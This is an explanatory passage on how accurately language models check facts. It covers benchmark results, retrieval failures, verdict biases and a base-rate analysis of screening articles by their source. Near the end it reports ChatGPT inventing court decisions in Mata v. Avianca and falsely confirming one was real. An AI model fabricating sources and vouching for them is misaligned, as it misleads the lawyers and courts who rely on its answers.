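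Methods based on spread look for unusual patterns in how accounts share a story. They don't work on an article that nobody has shared yet, and a surprising true story may spread much like a false one.

### How accurate is automated checking?

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on about 6,100 claims. The American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had already rated each claim on a six-point scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The team scored the models by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones.

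Without web search, the standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Models trained to reason before answering did little better. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search than without it and rarely cited a web page.

The team then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. Scores more than tripled on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and when the software retrieved six summaries per claim, the right one was among them 98% of the time, so the models mainly had to find the answer and copy it. Web search probably helped GPT-4o in the same way, since 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim it was checking.

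Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *CommunityFact*, tested some newer models on claims from the social network X. They started with 2025 posts where volunteers had added a correction or context through X's Community Notes feature. GPT-5.5 turned the posts and notes into 15,992 separate claims in five languages, each labelled true or false. The table gives macro-F1 for the 3,578 claims in the test set.

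| Model | Alone | With reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.84 |

A program that called every claim true would score 0.39, so GPT-5-nano was no use on its own. Web search helped all three models more than reasoning did. When the researchers independently checked a sample of the labels, they agreed with 90.3% of them, so some of Grok's apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels.

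Volunteers had already found good sources for these claims, and the notes had been public for months. Breaking news is harder to check. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LiveFact*, used a language model to help write 4,392 claims about news events of November 2025. They gave 18 models the evidence available three days before each event, on the day, and three days after. People decided which claims each set of evidence could settle, and the right answer for the rest was "ambiguous".

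With the latest evidence, GPT-5.1 was right about 81% of the claims and GPT-5.2 about 77%. The best model, Alibaba's open Qwen3-235B, reached 82%.

Three days before the events, 84% of the claims were still ambiguous. GPT-5.2 labelled 81% of the claims correctly, while Llama 3.3 70B got only 24% right because it repeatedly labelled claims real or fake without enough evidence. A program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 84%, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.30, compared with 0.64 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 therefore correctly identified some of the claims that the early evidence had already settled.

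### When the search finds the wrong evidence

A system that works on one kind of claim may fail on another. Usmanova and colleagues tested SANCTUARY, the runner-up in a 2025 fact-checking contest. It had a macro-F1 of 0.70 on SciFact, which has claims written by experts and about 5,000 scientific abstracts to search. On ClimateCheck, which has climate claims from social media and 394,000 abstracts, it scored 0.31, slightly below the 0.33 for random guessing.

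Much of the problem was finding the evidence. The first five documents that SANCTUARY retrieved included 65% of the relevant ones on SciFact but only 12% on ClimateCheck. The ClimateCheck claims came from social media, where people don't write like scientists, and on average they shared less than 5% of their words with the abstracts needed to check them.

Poor evidence can make a model less accurate than no evidence. Giving Llama 3.1 70B retrieved documents along with the claim lowered its accuracy on ClimateCheck by 19 percentage points. Replacing retrieved documents with the correct ones raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 points across the study's four datasets. The contest rules limited SANCTUARY to small open models and one minute per claim, so better systems exist. However, a leading closed model also did worse with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone.

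A simple classifier that saw only the words of the claims scored 0.59 on ClimateCheck, nearly twice SANCTUARY's score. The wording of a claim in that collection evidently reveals a lot about its label, so a good score doesn't prove that a system has checked any facts.

Newer models can do very well on narrower tasks. *SciTrue* (2026) describes a system for a contest on scientific claims. With GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 added, the system reached 96.2% accuracy on pairs of claims in development tests. In the official test, it came first in three of four categories and tied for first in the other.

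These results only partly support Sohail and colleagues' 2023 statement that identifying fake text was a well-established field with significant accuracy. Researchers had an agreed procedure and many test collections, but models released a year or more later still did badly on PolitiFact's claims without search, and a leading system from 2025 did no better than guessing on ClimateCheck. The statement is closer to the truth now, at least for claims that good published sources can settle.

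### What can sway a model's verdict?

A language model that judges claims can be affected by things unrelated to the evidence. According to research summarised in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026), models that evaluate other models' answers tend to be influenced by the order of the answers and to favour longer answers and their own. Models built for reasoning also show such biases.

The speaker's identity can also affect a model's verdict. Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026), in *Unequal Verdicts*, gave six models 8,243 statements, each with three versions of the speaker's job title, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman". Depending on the model, between 9.8% and 35.1% of statements received different verdicts across the three versions. Some of this may be chance, since a model can answer the same question differently twice. Consistent leanings against one gender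 were small.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes a more extreme case from a study by Germani and Spitale. A model's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the researchers attributed it to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government. The experiment measured agreement with an opinion rather than a judgment of fact, but a fact-checking program that is given the speaker's name could make a similar mistake.

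Citations can mislead models even when the claim is true. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, attached real and invented citations to true and false claims. Seven models made more errors with either kind of citation than with none. Invented citations attached to true claims had the strongest effect, raising error rates by 3 to 22 percentage points. Looking up the reference, as in the Canberra example, is safer than asking a model whether the sentence seems right.

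Tone and subject also affect a model's verdict when it sees only the article. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had a model rewrite political news in a neutral tone without changing the facts. Of the 22 fake articles that Llama 3.1 8B had correctly identified in their original form, it labelled 10 as real after the rewrite. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, the rate at which GPT-5.2 wrongly labelled true stories as fake was 8.8 percentage points higher for entertainment than for hard news. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap.

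Evidence may limit some of these biases. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) found that slanted instructions changed about half of the documents that a system using Llama 3.1 retrieved, but shifted its final verdicts by only 0 to 4%.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that models rating the quality of answers favoured those labelled as human-written over those labelled as machine-written. If models judge truth in the same way, passing the label "written by ChatGPT" to the second step of the two-step procedure would make a "fake" verdict more likely, even if every fact in the article were correct. A program can compare claims with evidence without this label, so it's safer to leave it out.

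### Does it help to establish the source first?

Suppose a website receives 1,000 articles, 200 written by ChatGPT and 800 by people, and 10% of each group are false. Its source detector flags 90% of ChatGPT's articles and 1% of people's. Its fact-checker flags 80% of false articles and 10% of true ones.

If the website follows the two-step procedure, the first step passes on 180 articles by ChatGPT and 8 by people. About 19 of these 188 are false. The fact-checker catches 15 of them and wrongly flags 17 true articles, so 47% of its flags are right. If the website checks everything instead, it catches 80 of the 100 false articles and wrongly flags 90 true ones, so again 47% of the flags are right.

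The first step saves the website 812 checks, but picking 188 articles at random would save just as many. A random selection would also contain about 19 false articles, and the fact-checker would still catch 15 of them.

The source detector is quite accurate, so its errors aren't the problem. Let $q_M$ and $q_H$ be the shares of machine-written and human-written articles that are false, and let $m$ be the share of articles passing the first step that are machine-written. The share of those articles that are false is then

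$$q = q_H + m\,(q_M - q_H)$$

Here $m$ is 180/188, or 0.96. When ChatGPT and people are equally likely to write something false, the second term is zero and $q$ stays at 10%, however good the source detector is. The table shows what happens if the share of ChatGPT's articles that are false changes while the share for people stays at 10%.

| ChatGPT's articles that are false | Two steps: false articles caught | Two steps: flags that are right | Check everything: false articles caught | Check everything: flags that are right |
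|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 of 84 | 16% | 67 of 84 | 42% |
| 10% | 15 of 100 | 47% | 80 of 100 | 47% |
| 50% | 73 of 180 | 88% | 144 of 180 | 64% |

Knowing the source helps only if it predicts falsehood. When half of ChatGPT's articles are false, the two-step procedure gives much more reliable flags. It still misses most of the false articles, but a website with time to check only 188 articles would catch 73 false ones this way, compared with about 27 if it chose articles at random. When ChatGPT is more accurate than people, the first step selects the articles that are less likely to be false.

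Which row is realistic depends on who is using ChatGPT and why. A propaganda campaign might resemble the last row. For ordinary reference writing, *LLMPEDIA* (2026) audited 20,092 claims in encyclopedia articles written by language models and found less than 2% of them false. As the topics became more obscure, the share of claims the audit could confirm fell from 94% to 56%. Most of the rest were unverifiable, and some of those may also be false, so the true error rate could be well above 2%.

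A website that can check every article can still use the source detector afterwards. In the 50% case, a fact-checker's flag is right 88% of the time if the source detector also flagged the article, and about 50% of the time if it didn't. An editor could then review the articles that only the fact-checker flagged more carefully before deleting any. This calculation assumes that the fact-checker is equally accurate on human and machine text. That may not be true of a system that judges by style, such as the detectors that mistook ChatGPT's paraphrases of real news for fake news.

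### Which question does each task need?

For exams and application essays, the source is usually what matters. The American master's programme in the study by Isley and colleagues forbade applicants to use AI, so an essay by ChatGPT broke the rule even if everything in it was true.

Judging a customer review also depends mainly on knowing its source, because nobody can look up whether a stranger enjoyed a meal. In August 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission announced a rule banning reviews by people who don't exist or who never used the product, and it gave AI-generated fake reviews as an example. But an AI-text detector can't show whether a real customer had the experience, since people can also invent reviews.

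News readers mostly need to know whether a claim is true. A false claim about an election needs correcting whether a person or a program wrote it. Singh and colleagues note that X users increasingly ask Grok in public to judge claims circulating there.

The same goes for medical advice. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT, and was hospitalized with bromide poisoning. His doctors never saw the conversation, so they couldn't tell exactly what ChatGPT had written. They didn't need to know this to treat him, and the same advice from a friend would have been just as dangerous.

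Investigators of influence campaigns need to know both who wrote a text and whether it is true. In May 2024, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* described five campaigns, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used OpenAI's models. All of them mixed AI-generated material with other content, such as text written by people. Detecting the AI-generated text can help investigators link posts to one operation, but it would miss the human-written posts, and it doesn't show which claims need correcting. The main deception may also be about who is posting, since a campaign can spread true stories through fake accounts.

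In the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers submitted a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it said yes. The opposing lawyers exposed the problem by trying to find the decisions. They didn't need a detector for AI-written text to do this. ChatGPT's involvement explained the error, and learning of it gave the court reason to doubt the other citations from the same research. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool for help, but faulted them for standing by the fake decisions after the court had questioned them.
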